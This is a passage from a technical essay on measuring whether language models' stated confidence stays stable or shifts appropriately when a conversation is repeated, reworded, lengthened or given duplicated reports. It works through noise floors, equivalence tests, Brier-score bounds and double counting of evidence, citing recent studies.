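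One remedy is to state the protocol in the conversation, for example by telling the model that the software asks every question twice, whatever the answer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, go further and use invented cases in which each prompt gives the starting probability, every source's record of correct and incorrect measurements, and which reports merely pass on earlier ones. The cases are designed so that the arrangement and wording of the reports carry no further information about the answer. A simple program can calculate the correct probability from the prompt alone, so a hidden protocol can't explain a model's wrong answer.

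Another remedy is to test the claim that a repeated question is evidence. If the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 7/12, it should lower the log-odds by 0.54 from any starting point, which takes 80% to 70%, 50% to 37%, and 95% to 92%. A model whose confidence drops ten points every time is not following that rule. The comparison is only approximate, since users may be better at spotting mistakes on some questions than on others.

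### Changing one's mind by thinking longer

A reasoner with limited computing power may have good reason to change its confidence after thinking for longer, even without new evidence. The criterion so far doesn't allow for this. Neither does standard probability theory, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start, an assumption known as logical omniscience. Real reasoners don't meet that assumption. Someone asked whether 17 × 23 is 391 might reasonably be 60% confident at a glance and 100% confident after working it out, without learning anything new about the world.

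The statistician I. J. Good called probabilities that change in this way "dynamic". One of his examples was a chess program whose estimate of its winning chances improves as it analyzes a position, though it had the full position from the start. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1967 that the usual arguments for obeying the laws of probability only require people to respect the logical facts they know. The philosopher Daniel Garber showed how to keep a person's probabilities coherent without assuming that the person knows every logical truth. On his approach, learning that one statement follows from another can shift a person's probabilities much as an observation does.

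A model may also need time to recall historical facts. Suppose it is unsure at first whether the Suez Canal opened in 1869 or 1896. Given more time, it recalls that Eugénie attended the opening as empress of France and that the French monarchy fell in 1870. Its confidence in 1869 should rise, although the conversation contains no new evidence. If the user's second question provided the extra time, an invariance test would count this rise as an error.

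However, further thought doesn't justify every kind of change. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. Consider the claim that a very distant digit of π is 7. Until the algorithm can work out the digit, its probability should be about 10%. Afterwards it will be close to 0% or 100%. This means there is a 10% chance of a rise of about 90 points and a 90% chance of a fall of about 10 points, which average out to zero. The paper proves more generally that, in the long run, the algorithm's current probability approximately equals its expected future probability. Thinking may change a probability a lot, but a reasoner should not expect it to rise or fall on average, because it should already have adjusted its probability for any change it expects.

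He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this principle into a test that needs no correct answers. They record a model's belief at the beginning and end of its reasoning on many questions and fit a line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The Martingale score, M, should be zero. If it is 0.1, a claim that starts at 80% confidence gains, on average, four percentage points more than one that starts at 40%. In tests on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on academic papers, models widely tended to move further toward the side they already favored.

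Higher scores went together with less accurate forecasts, which suggests that much of the movement was unjustified. Some of it may have been justified, because a model whose first estimates are too cautious would also tend to move further in the direction it was leaning, and would be right to. The evidence is less direct for stated confidence, because a second language model estimated the beliefs by reading the reasoning.

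Lacombe and colleagues found that confidence also changed foreseeably with reasoning time. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned for longer about the climate statements, the average confidence level it assigned rose further above the experts' levels. Reasoning beyond a modest amount of time improved accuracy little or not at all.

### Giving both runs the same room to think

These averages can reveal a bias over many questions, but they can't show whether a change on one question came from the added turn or from the extra thinking. To separate the two, the tester has to give both runs the same reasoning budget. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) define this budget as the maximum number of tokens a model may use for reasoning before it answers, and use limits of roughly 0, 128, 512 and 2,048.

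Their measurements don't settle how the budget affects confidence, because fewer than half of the responses were usable and two of the reported results conflict. The smaller model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 points at every budget. Expected calibration error can't be smaller than that gap, so it should be above 0.25, but they report 0.015 at the largest budget.

An equal limit on reasoning isn't quite enough, because a model may stop well before the limit, and text outside the reasoning can also help it compute. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studied meaningless filler, such as rows of dots or numbers. Kimi K2.5, told not to reason in words, solved 28.7% of a set of equation problems without filler. It solved 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots before answering, and 45.8% when it counted to 25 instead. In related tests on other open-weight models, filler helped when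 it came between the question and the answer but not when it came before the question.

An added turn can therefore change the result even if the model ignores the turn's content. A tester can reduce this risk by putting the added turns before the question, or by adding the same amount of neutral text to the source case. Neither is possible when the change is asking the question again. The tester can then add a third run in which the model reasons for longer without being asked again. If its confidence moves as much as it did when the user repeated the question, the extra reasoning is enough to explain the change.

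With equal budgets, a failed test is good evidence that the stated confidence is unreliable, even where it is poor evidence that the model reasoned badly. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal thoughts. The model might recall Eugénie under the new wording but not the old one, and both runs could then be rational given what it recalled. But the user still gets two different numbers for the same claim, based on the same evidence and the same amount of thinking, and has no way to know which to rely on.

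### Where the demand for equal confidence is justified

Each of the five kinds of change can carry evidence in some circumstances, so none of them always justifies requiring the model to state the same confidence. The table lists doubt separately from neutral re-asking because a user who doubts an answer may have a reason.

| Change | Is the demand justified? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
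| Repeating a claim or report | Under a condition | The conversation makes clear that the repeats come from one original observation |
| Asking again, neutrally | Under a condition | The model knows that the question comes again whatever it answers, and has no extra room to reason |
| Asking again, with doubt | Unjustified | The doubt may reflect something the user knows |
| Adding length | Under a condition | The added text is irrelevant given the rest of the conversation, and both runs have equal room to reason |
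| Rephrasing | Under a condition | The claim and the strength of the evidence stay the same, and the choice of words gives nothing away |
| Reordering | Under a condition | The order carries no information, as when someone shuffles independent reports |

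## Scoring the tests: noise, tolerance and the score that never moves

Even where a tester can rightly expect equal confidence in both versions of a conversation, the two numbers can differ because a model's output varies from run to run. The tester has to know the noise floor, which is the variation in stated confidence when the same input is run again, before attributing a difference to the change in the conversation.

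### The noise floor

A language model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most probable token and give identical outputs for identical requests, but often it doesn't. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites three studies from 2025 that found such differences. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) attributes them to small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic and to unannounced updates to the model by its provider.

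The amount of noise depends heavily on the task. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models ten times each at temperature zero on tasks that require calling a software tool. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks switched between success and failure. But in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a language model that graded answers changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero. The same paper describes an estimated effect that went from +23.3 to −9.3 percentage points when the researchers repeated nominally the same experiment.

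*DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how models count objects in images, measured its noise floor before comparing anything. It ran every model three times in every condition and found a pooled standard deviation, σ, of 0.70 percentage points. Two single runs then count as different only if the gap between them exceeds

1.96 × σ × √2

The threshold includes a factor of √2 because both runs vary. Noise alone exceeds the threshold about 5% of the time. For σ = 0.70, the threshold is 1.9 points.

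That figure applies to average scores on a whole test, and confidence on a single question can vary much more. Suppose a model's stated confidence about the Suez Canal has a standard deviation of 7 points between identical runs. The threshold is then 19 points, so one run at 80% and another at 70% would not show that asking again had any effect. If the tester averages ten runs of each case, the threshold falls by a factor of √10, to about 6 points, and a drop in the average from 80% to 70% exceeds it.

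The floor may also differ between the source case and the follow-up case, so a tester has to repeat both. *DecoyCount* found a larger floor in its neutral condition than in the one that gave the model a cue.

### A scoring procedure

For one question, the whole procedure looks like this:

1. Before running anything, fix the claim, the wording of the confidence request, the model's settings and the largest drift that will count as harmless.
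2. Run the source case twenty times and divide the runs at random into two sets of ten. If the conversation contains an earlier answer from the model, paste the same answer into every run. Always ask about the same claim, for example "How likely is it that the Suez Canal opened in 1869?"
3. Run the follow-up case ten times with the same pasted answer and the same request. Mix these runs with the source runs, so that an unannounced update to the model affects both.
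4. Average the confidences in each set. The signed drift is the follow-up average minus the average of the first source set, and the absolute drift is its size without the sign.
5. Convert the averages to log-odds and calculate both kinds of drift again.
6. Calculate the drift between the two source sets in the same way. This is the rerun drift, which noise produces on its own.

The tester then repeats this for many questions and averages the results. For conversations with many turns, the tester can also use scores that track confidence across all the turns, such as InfoECE and Kendall's τ (see the section on longer conversations).

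Mean signed drift measures whether a change to the conversation makes the model more or less confident overall, while mean absolute drift measures how far its confidence moves on average, in either direction. Suppose a change raises confidence by 0.1 on 50 questions and lowers it by 0.1 on another 50. The mean signed drift is zero, but the mean absolute drift is 0.1, and every user gets a different number from the one they would have got without the change.

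This kind of cancellation occurred when Chen and colleagues reworded the requests in their tool-calling tasks in four ways that kept the meaning. With each wording, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded on 80% to 82% of the tasks, but it was a different set of tasks each time. The task-by-task differences between wordings had standard deviations of 16 to 21 points.

Absolute drift has its own drawback, because noise can only increase it. With a standard deviation of 7 points, two single runs of the same input differ by about 8 points on average, and two averages of ten runs differ by about 2.5. The tester therefore can't interpret an absolute drift of 2.5 points after a change without comparing it with the rerun drift from step 6.

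The mean drift can even have opposite signs on the two scales. For example, if confidence rises from 50% to 60% on one question and falls from 98% to 90% on another, the mean drift in probability is +1 percentage point. In log-odds, the changes are +0.41 and −1.69, so the mean is −0.64. Probability is the better scale for measuring how far the numbers on users' screens moved, while log-odds is better for measuring how much evidence the model has behaved as if it received.

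### Showing that confidence stayed the same

Suppose a tester tries a change on 200 questions and finds a mean signed drift of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. The standard error of the mean is 0.15 / √200 = 0.0106. An ordinary significance test divides the mean by its standard error, which gives 0.94. This is below the threshold of about 1.97 for significance at the 5% level.

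A ratio that isn't significant doesn't show that confidence is stable. If the tester had used only 20 questions and found a mean drift of 0.05, the ratio would have been 1.49, which is also not significant. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that a small enough evaluation can't detect anything, so a careless tester would conclude that confidence is stable in every test.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first declares a margin, the smallest drift that would matter in practice, and then has to show that the mean drift is smaller than that. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the true mean is −0.03 or lower, and one against the possibility that it is 0.03 or higher. For the 200 questions they give

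(0.01 + 0.03) / 0.0106 = 3.77

(0.03 − 0.01) / 0.0106 = 1.89

Both exceed 1.65, the critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the tester can conclude that the mean drift lies within the margin. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which uses the same margin for a different quantity, notes that this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside ±0.03. Here the interval runs from −0.008 to 0.028. With the same mean and standard deviation but only 100 questions, it would run from −0.015 to 0.035, and the test would fail.

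The results depend on the margin, so its size should be justified. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because this was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. For stated confidence, a 3-point margin is lenient near the ends of the scale, where a rise from 96% to 99% requires a likelihood ratio of 4.1. A second margin in log-odds is therefore worth setting.

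The questions also have to be independent. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, tested the same English sentences in several languages and acknowledges that treating the results as independent was a simplification. Similarly, five rewordings of one question about the canal aren't independent, so the tester should average their results and count them as one question.

Adding questions usually helps more than adding runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that on programming problems, even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only about 14% for the median model, because about 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. Stated confidence is probably noisier than those outcomes. Still, if single runs in the example vary by 0.08 and each average covers ten runs, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.036, and removing it would lower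 the overall standard deviation only from 0.15 to 0.146.

Nearly all of that spread is therefore real. If the drifts follow a bell curve, confidence moved up or down by more than 0.10 on about half of the 200 questions. The equivalence test showed only that these movements almost cancel out. To claim that confidence is stable on individual questions, a tester has to subtract the rerun drift from the absolute drift on each question and show that the average excess is also below a margin.

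### What drift costs

As an earlier section showed, at least one of two unequal confidences must be wrong by half the drift. There is a similar bound for squared error, which connects drift to the Brier score. Let r be the right probability given the evidence, which is the same in both runs, and let m be the midpoint of c₁ and c₂. Then

c₁ − r = (m − r) + (c₁ − c₂)/2

c₂ − r = (m − r) − (c₁ − c₂)/2

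When we square both lines and take their average, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

½ [(c₁ − r)² + (c₂ − r)²] = (m − r)² + (c₁ − c₂)²/4

Because (m − r)² can't be negative, the average squared distance from the right probability is at least (c₁ − c₂)²/4. It equals that minimum when r is halfway between the two confidences.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) prove a more general result in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*. They give a model the same problem with different amounts of evidence and split the squared error of its confidence into two parts. The first is the error in the problem's average confidence. The second grows whenever confidence and the chance of success change by different amounts. If two versions of a problem have equal chances of success, the second part is exactly (c₁ − c₂)²/4, where c₁ and c₂ are the model's confidence on each version.

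The expected Brier score of a confidence c is r(1 − r) + (c − r)², where r is the probability that the answer is correct. The first term is unavoidable uncertainty. Drift between two runs increases the second, adding at least a quarter of the squared drift to their average score. For confidences of 80% and 70%, that minimum is 0.0025. In the example with 200 questions, the mean squared drift is 0.15² + 0.01² = 0.0226, which adds at least about 0.006. The models on *ConfidenceBench* scored between 0.103 and 0.367, so drift of this size affects the Brier score much less than ordinary overconfidence can.

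A small shift in stated confidence can change a decision. A program that acts on its own above 75% and otherwise asks a human would act at 80% and ask at 70%. If a rule like this uses the model's confidence, the tester should also report the share of questions where the confidence crosses the threshold, and compare it with the share where it crosses when the conversation is rerun unchanged.

The bound shows that there is some error when c₁ and c₂ differ, but it can't show that either is accurate. If they are equal, the bound only requires the squared error to be at least zero, which is true of any confidence, however bad.

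### The model that always says 90%

The extreme case from an earlier section, a model that always states 90% confidence, also gets perfect results on these scores, even though its confidence is useless for telling a firm answer from a guess. Its noise floor is zero, it passes an equivalence test with any margin, and its confidence never crosses a threshold on any question.

Real models can come close to a score that never moves. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a Qwen reasoning model about 1,500 facts, each worded in two ways. Its average stated confidence differed by only 0.025 between the wordings. But the model stated almost complete certainty for nearly every answer, including wrong ones, and Matta and colleagues call its consistency vacuous. Stating probabilities close to 1 also made it seem to respect the rule for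 multiplying probabilities, since 1 × 1 = 1.

They contrast this with the agreement among 16 sampled answers, which differed by 0.163 between wordings and was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They read the difference as real sensitivity to wording, but a noise floor would have been useful because much of the difference may be sampling noise. If a model gives its most common answer half the time, agreement differs by 0.14 on average between two sets of 16 samples from the same prompt.

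### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

The most thorough attempt to score both steadiness and responsiveness comes from Xia and colleagues, who define three measures.

To measure robustness to prompt changes, the researchers ask each question with ten differently worded instructions and keep the runs whose answers mean the same as the answer to the first wording. They calculate the standard deviation of the confidences in those runs, average it over all questions and subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means that confidence was the same in all the kept runs for each question.

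For stability, they keep the prompt fixed and sample ten answers at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o groups the answers by meaning, so "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein" go in the same group. The score is again 1 minus the average standard deviation, here calculated only within the largest group.

Sensitivity compares the largest group of answers with the smallest. Let D be the average gap in confidence between an answer from one group and an answer from the other, and W the average gap between two answers within the largest group. The score is the average of |D − W| over all questions. A method that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.

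Their simulation, described earlier, tested a method that was given only the difficulty of each question. They call this method constant because it gives every answer to a question the same confidence. The full comparison also includes a method that always gives 50%, one that gives 0% or 100% at random with odds set by the difficulty, and an oracle that is given the correctness of each answer.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
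|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant for each question | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Always 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

Only the sensitivity score reveals the flaw in the constant method. The random method scores 0.18 on sensitivity without using the answers, because the formula takes the absolute value of D − W and so counts chance differences in either direction. A low positive score is therefore weak evidence that a method responds to an answer's meaning.

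Xia and colleagues then tested ten confidence methods on eleven models, which have 7 to 123 billion parameters except for GPT-4o, whose size is not public. They used 1,000 test questions from each of four factual question sets. The results for stated confidence, averaged over the models, resemble those of the constant method. The last column gives the sensitivity of P(True) for comparison.

| Question set | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | Sensitivity of P(True) |
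|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| PopQA | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| TriviaQA | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Steady confidence was not necessarily accurate. On PopQA, where the models did worst, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98 but a calibration error of 0.61.

Low sensitivity is sometimes appropriate, since a model that considers 1869 and 1859 equally likely should give both the same confidence. But if one answer is right and the other wrong, a good measure should usually separate them. For P(True), sensitivity was 0.231 when the two groups of answers were both right or both wrong, and 0.347 when only one was right. For stated confidence, the figures were 0.084 and 0.089, so correctness made almost no difference.

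Most of these models date from 2024, but *Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports a similar result. Models answered questions about spatial and physical reasoning, and a second turn led them to change many of their answers. Their mean confidence never moved by more than 0.079. GPT-5.6 Luna gave in at an adjusted rate of 61 points in one condition, while its mean confidence rose by 0.033. These are signed means, so larger changes on individual questions could have canceled out.

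*Identifying Influences on Language Model Trustworthiness* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study above, offers a possible explanation. It traced statements of confidence back to training texts and found signs that models learn general ways of sounding certain without learning when certainty is appropriate. If so, the confidence a model states would depend more on the form of the request than on the answer.

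### How hard the robustness test was

The robustness scores look better than they should, partly because the test was easy. Xia and colleagues reworded only the instructions, for example from "Answer the question, give ONLY the answer" to "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question", and left the questions unchanged. They asked for stated confidence in a separate step after the answer, with the same wording each time, so the model's input at that step was nearly the same in every run.

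They also kept only the wordings that led to equivalent answers. This holds the answer fixed, but it removed 12% of the wordings on TriviaQA and 36% on PopQA. A model that changes its answer when the instructions change is probably unsure of it, so the filter likely removed many of the cases where confidence would have moved most. Asking about one fixed claim, as in the procedure above, avoids this problem.

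When Xia and colleagues changed the confidence request instead of the instructions, average robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, meaning the typical standard deviation rose from 0.014 to 0.087. Their seven requests used different numerical scales and, in two cases, phrases such as "highly likely", so some of the variation comes from converting phrases to numbers.

An average can also hide a few very large failures. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave equivalent answers to all ten instructions, but stated 100% confidence after five and 0% after the other five. If this happened on 4% of questions and confidence never changed on the rest, robustness would still be 0.98. The paper proves that if confidences never differ by more than 0.1, robustness must be at least 0.95, but a score of 0.95 doesn't prove that the differences stay within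 0.1. Testers should report the largest drifts as well as the average.

### Pairing every invariance test with a sensitivity test

A high score on an invariance test means little until the same model, asked in the same way, has shown that its confidence can move. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) took a similar precaution in comparing designs for language models. It found that several designs performed equally well, within a small margin. To check that the measurement was not too crude to find any difference, it ran the same comparison on a design that did differ and detected the difference.

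Every invariance relation for stated confidence needs a paired sensitivity test that looks as similar as possible but changes the evidence. The table gives a template in which the claim is always that the canal opened in 1869. A placebo turn is an added exchange that is irrelevant to the question.

| Invariance test | Paired sensitivity test | Confidence should |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the handbook's report | Add a report from a second, independent source | Rise |
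| Ask the question again | Add the handbook, then ask again | Rise |
| Add a placebo turn | Add a turn of the same length that contains the handbook's date | Rise |
| Rephrase "the handbook confirms 1869" | Change it to "the handbook suggests 1869" | Fall |
| Shuffle several independent reports | Shuffle them in the same way and change the date in one | Fall |

The tester keeps the confidence request, the settings and the number of runs the same in both tests. The model passes if its drift stays within the margin in the invariance test and, in the sensitivity test, goes in the right direction by clearly more than the margin. If the likelihood ratio is known, the tester can also check the size. With the handbook from earlier sections, correct updating adds 1.10 to the log-odds. Four invented models might respond to the third pair of tests as follows:

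| Model | After the placebo turn | After the handbook | Changes in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 80% → 80% | 80% → 92% | 0 and 1.10 |
| Always says 90% | 90% → 90% | 90% → 90% | 0 and 0 |
| Reacts to any added text | 80% → 90% | 80% → 90% | 0.81 and 0.81 |
| Updates too little | 80% → 81% | 80% → 90% | 0.06 and 0.81 |

The second model would pass if it were given only the placebo test, and the third would pass if it were given only the handbook test. The last model makes small errors on both tests, but its confidence responds mainly to evidence.

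Li and colleagues' experiments show why the two tests should match in length and form. Some of their questions take three steps and need a separate paragraph of evidence for each. They replaced any missing paragraph with a related but unhelpful one, so the prompt always contained three. They measured confidence as the probability that the model would choose to answer rather than ask for more information. With only the first two useful paragraphs, confidence averaged 0.71, although the model answered correctly just 6% of the time. In a sensitivity test that merely added a helpful-looking paragraph, this rise in confidence would have counted as a success.

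Li and colleagues score sensitivity by correlating the change in confidence with the change in how often the model answers correctly, which they estimate from ten sampled answers for each set of evidence. The correlations they report for the stated confidence of four untrained models on medical and factual questions range from about 0.1 to 0.4. Noise in the estimated success rates probably lowers these correlations somewhat. A correlation also ignores size, so a model whose confidence always moved a tenth as far as it should could still get a perfect 1. The template avoids this by comparing the changes directly.

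Stated confidence does sometimes respond to the evidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model's confidence was highest when the evidence was strong and clear, and lower when it was weaker or when information was missing. But the model did not respond appropriately when pieces of evidence conflicted. A model that is sensitive to one kind of change may not be sensitive to another, which is a reason to pair each test with its own sensitivity test instead of using one for all of them.

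### Round numbers and ceilings

Both kinds of test can mislead because models state confidence in coarse steps. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored texts and gave a confidence for each score, and about 30% of all the confidences were exactly 0.80.

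Suppose a model has a finer-grained internal confidence and rounds it to the nearest ten when stating it. A change from 76% to 84% then produces no drift, while a change from 84% to 86% produces a drift of ten points. Zero drift on one question is therefore weak evidence that the model's internal confidence stayed the same.

Rounding distorts averages less. If the internal values are spread evenly and all rise by 2 points, one answer in five crosses a rounding boundary and jumps by ten, so the mean drift is still 2. But if most of the values are far from a boundary, most of the stated numbers won't change. Repeating the runs helps only if the model's noise is large enough to push some of those values across a boundary.

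A different scale may help a little. After adjusting for how well each model answered the questions, Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100. Every model improved, though GPT-5.2 rose only from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure where 1 means that confidence reflects everything the model used in answering. A tester who changes the scale has to change it in both runs.

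A model that already says 100% can't become more confident, so it will pass an invariance test if the change would have pushed its confidence up, and fail a sensitivity test that adds supporting evidence. In these cases the tester can add evidence against the claim. Log-odds are infinite at 100%, so the tester also has to cap the confidence before converting it, and the cap affects the result. A rise from 99% to 100% adds 0.70 to the log-odds if the cap is 99.5%, and 2.31 if it is 99.9%. The tester should choose the cap in advance and report how many confidences reached it.

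Questions on which the model starts with moderate confidence, such as 30% to 80%, are better, but choosing them can also create drift. Suppose a model usually gives a claim 95% confidence but once gives it 80% by chance. If the tester picks the claim because of that run, the model's confidence will rise back toward 95% in the next run, however the conversation changed. The tester should use one set of runs to choose the questions and another to measure drift.

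## Repeating a claim or a report

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 50% to the Suez Canal having opened in 1869 and 50% to 1896. It then reads a newspaper article that gives the year as 1869. If such articles are right 80% of the time, this one has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds of 1869 rise from 1 to 4, and the probability to 80%.

The model then sees the same article reprinted in a second newspaper. If it counts the reprint as a new report, it multiplies the odds by 4 again, which gives odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of 94%. This mistake is called double counting. The correct probability is still 80%, because a newspaper that reprints the article will print 1869 whether or not that year is right. Ten copies, each counted as new, would give odds of about a million to one.

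### What a second report adds

The value of a second report depends on how likely it was once the first had arrived. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report that adds nothing an epistemic Sybil, after the attacks in which one user of a network poses as many. In symbols, a report Z is an epistemic Sybil if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Here Θ is the unknown fact, R is the set of reports already received, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much learning Z reduces uncertainty about Θ on average. The wording of Z does not matter. A translation of the article, or an essay that takes its date from the article, adds no more information about the date than a reprint does.

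At the other extreme, the second newspaper might consult a different archive that shares no source with the first. Its article would then have its own likelihood ratio of 4, and the correct confidence would be 94%.

Many real reports fall between these extremes because they share a source but not all of their errors. Suppose two journalists look up the date in the same register, which is right with probability 0.875, and each has a 10% chance of swapping the last two digits. Either article alone is right with probability 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8, as before. The probability that both give 1869 is

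- 0.875 × 0.9² + 0.125 × 0.1² = 0.71 if the canal opened in 1869
- 0.125 × 0.9² + 0.875 × 0.1² = 0.11 if it opened in 1896

The two articles together have a likelihood ratio of 0.71 / 0.11 = 6.45. The second article therefore multiplies the odds by 6.45 / 4 = 1.6, where an independent article would multiply them by 4. It raises the odds because it makes a copying error less likely. But no number of articles can show whether the register is right, so the odds can never exceed 0.875 / 0.125 = 7.

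| Articles that give 1869 | Correct probability of 1869 |
|---|---|
| One article | 80.0% |
| One article and any number of reprints | 80.0% |
| Two articles based on the same register | 86.6% |
| Three articles based on the same register | 87.4% |
| Any number of articles based on the same register | At most 87.5% |
| Two independent articles | 94.1% |

Bara derives a similar ceiling for numerical measurements with normally distributed errors. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then k measurements are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten measurements are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of measurements is worth more than two. *Split the Labor* (2026) describes a similar method for combining evidence, which adds one term to the log-odds for each source and shrinks the terms of sources that depend on one another.

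To apply any of this, the model needs each report's provenance, the record of which original observation the report comes from. Provenance depends on the claim. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that two articles can share a measurement for one claim and carry independent evidence for another. For example, two accounts of the canal's opening might take the date from the same register even though each writer counted the ships in person.

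The text of the reports is often not enough to determine how confident the model should be. Bara proves that the same set of reports can call for different probabilities depending on where they came from. Suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to the second article being a copy and 50% to its being independent. A copy is certain to agree with the first article, so the probability of agreement is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if 1869 is right and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the model should raise its confidence from 80% to 86%. A tester can therefore require confidence to stay the same only if the conversation makes clear that the second article is a copy.

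Bara also measured how much double counting can distort a conclusion. Language-model agents wrote reports on synthetic documents, and a program combined the reports as if they were independent. The program's uncertainty intervals contained the true value 94% of the time with a single report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document.

### Seeing the same sentence again

Repeating a claim can make it more believable, even when nobody mistakes the repetition for a new source. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had college students rate 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, some of which appeared every time. The students judged the repeated statements, both true and false, more likely to be valid than the others. The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to process and take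 this ease as a sign of truth.

In 2023, Griffin and colleagues looked for the effect in OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a language model that is no longer in use. The model gave repeated statements higher truth ratings, but its ratings of how interesting, important or positive they were did not change significantly.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, ran a larger experiment on four newer but mostly small models. They used Griffin and colleagues' 100 statements, which are not available online, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Each run had two phases within one conversation:

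1. The model played a social media user and read five news feeds, one after another, each with four tweets. It could comment on a tweet, share it or ignore it. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and 15 other statements appeared once each.
2. The model rated four statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One was the repeated statement, and the other three were new.

The researchers made ten versions of the feeds for each statement and ran each version three times. They did this separately for ratings of truth, importance, interest and sentiment. Three of the models ran at two temperatures and GPT-5-nano at one, for 336,000 ratings in all. The table shows how much higher the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

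| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

The other three ratings are controls, because a model might give higher numbers to anything it has seen before, much as people tend to like familiar things more (the mere exposure effect). That could explain the results for Qwen2.5-7B, whose importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. For Gemma-3-4b, truth ratings rose the most, so Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that it shows a genuine illusory truth effect. But much of the increase in its truth ratings could still come from a general preference for familiar statements, since two of its control ratings rose by 0.6 or more.

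This distinction matters for explaining the effect but not for an invariance test. A truth rating that rises by a full point for no good reason is unreliable, even if the importance rating rises too.

Repetition raised the ratings of implausible statements the most. For Gemma-3-4b at temperature 1, the fitted line predicts that repetition raises the rating of a statement rated 2 by about 1.6 points, but that of a statement rated 6 by only 0.14. Running the same feeds again gave nearly identical ratings, so noise between reruns can't explain the shifts. However, the surrounding tweets accounted for about a quarter of the variance in ratings, as much as the differences between the statements themselves.

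The design compares statements that appeared five times with statements that had not appeared at all, so it does not separate the effect of repetition from that of the first appearance. A tweet's first appearance shows that somebody has made the claim, which may be weak evidence that it is true. Some of the increase could therefore be a reasonable response to the first appearance. A stricter test would compare five appearances with one.

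A truth rating is also only a proxy for confidence. A rating of 5 out of 7 could mean that the rater thinks the statement is probably true, or is certain that it is partly true. If the seven points stood for evenly spaced probabilities from 0% to 100%, a one-point rise from the middle of the scale would be a rise from 50% to 67%, which would require a likelihood ratio of 2.

### Stated confidence when one source looks like several

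Besides responding to familiarity, people may also mistake several reports from one source for reports from several sources. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* describes two experiments in which participants rated their confidence in a claim as the number of posts supporting it on a mock social media site increased. When there were few posts, participants gave repeated posts from one source about as much weight as posts from separate sources. Separate sources had more influence only as the number of posts grew.

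*GraphEcho* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests language models for the same confusion. Each model receives a network of evidence about a fictional scientific claim and states the probability that the claim is true. In one condition, one path leads from one study to the claim. In another, five paths lead from that study to the claim, for example through a result, a conclusion and a table entry that all report the same observation. In the last condition, the five paths come from five different studies. The two five-path conditions use the same wording for the evidence and differ only in the source labels.

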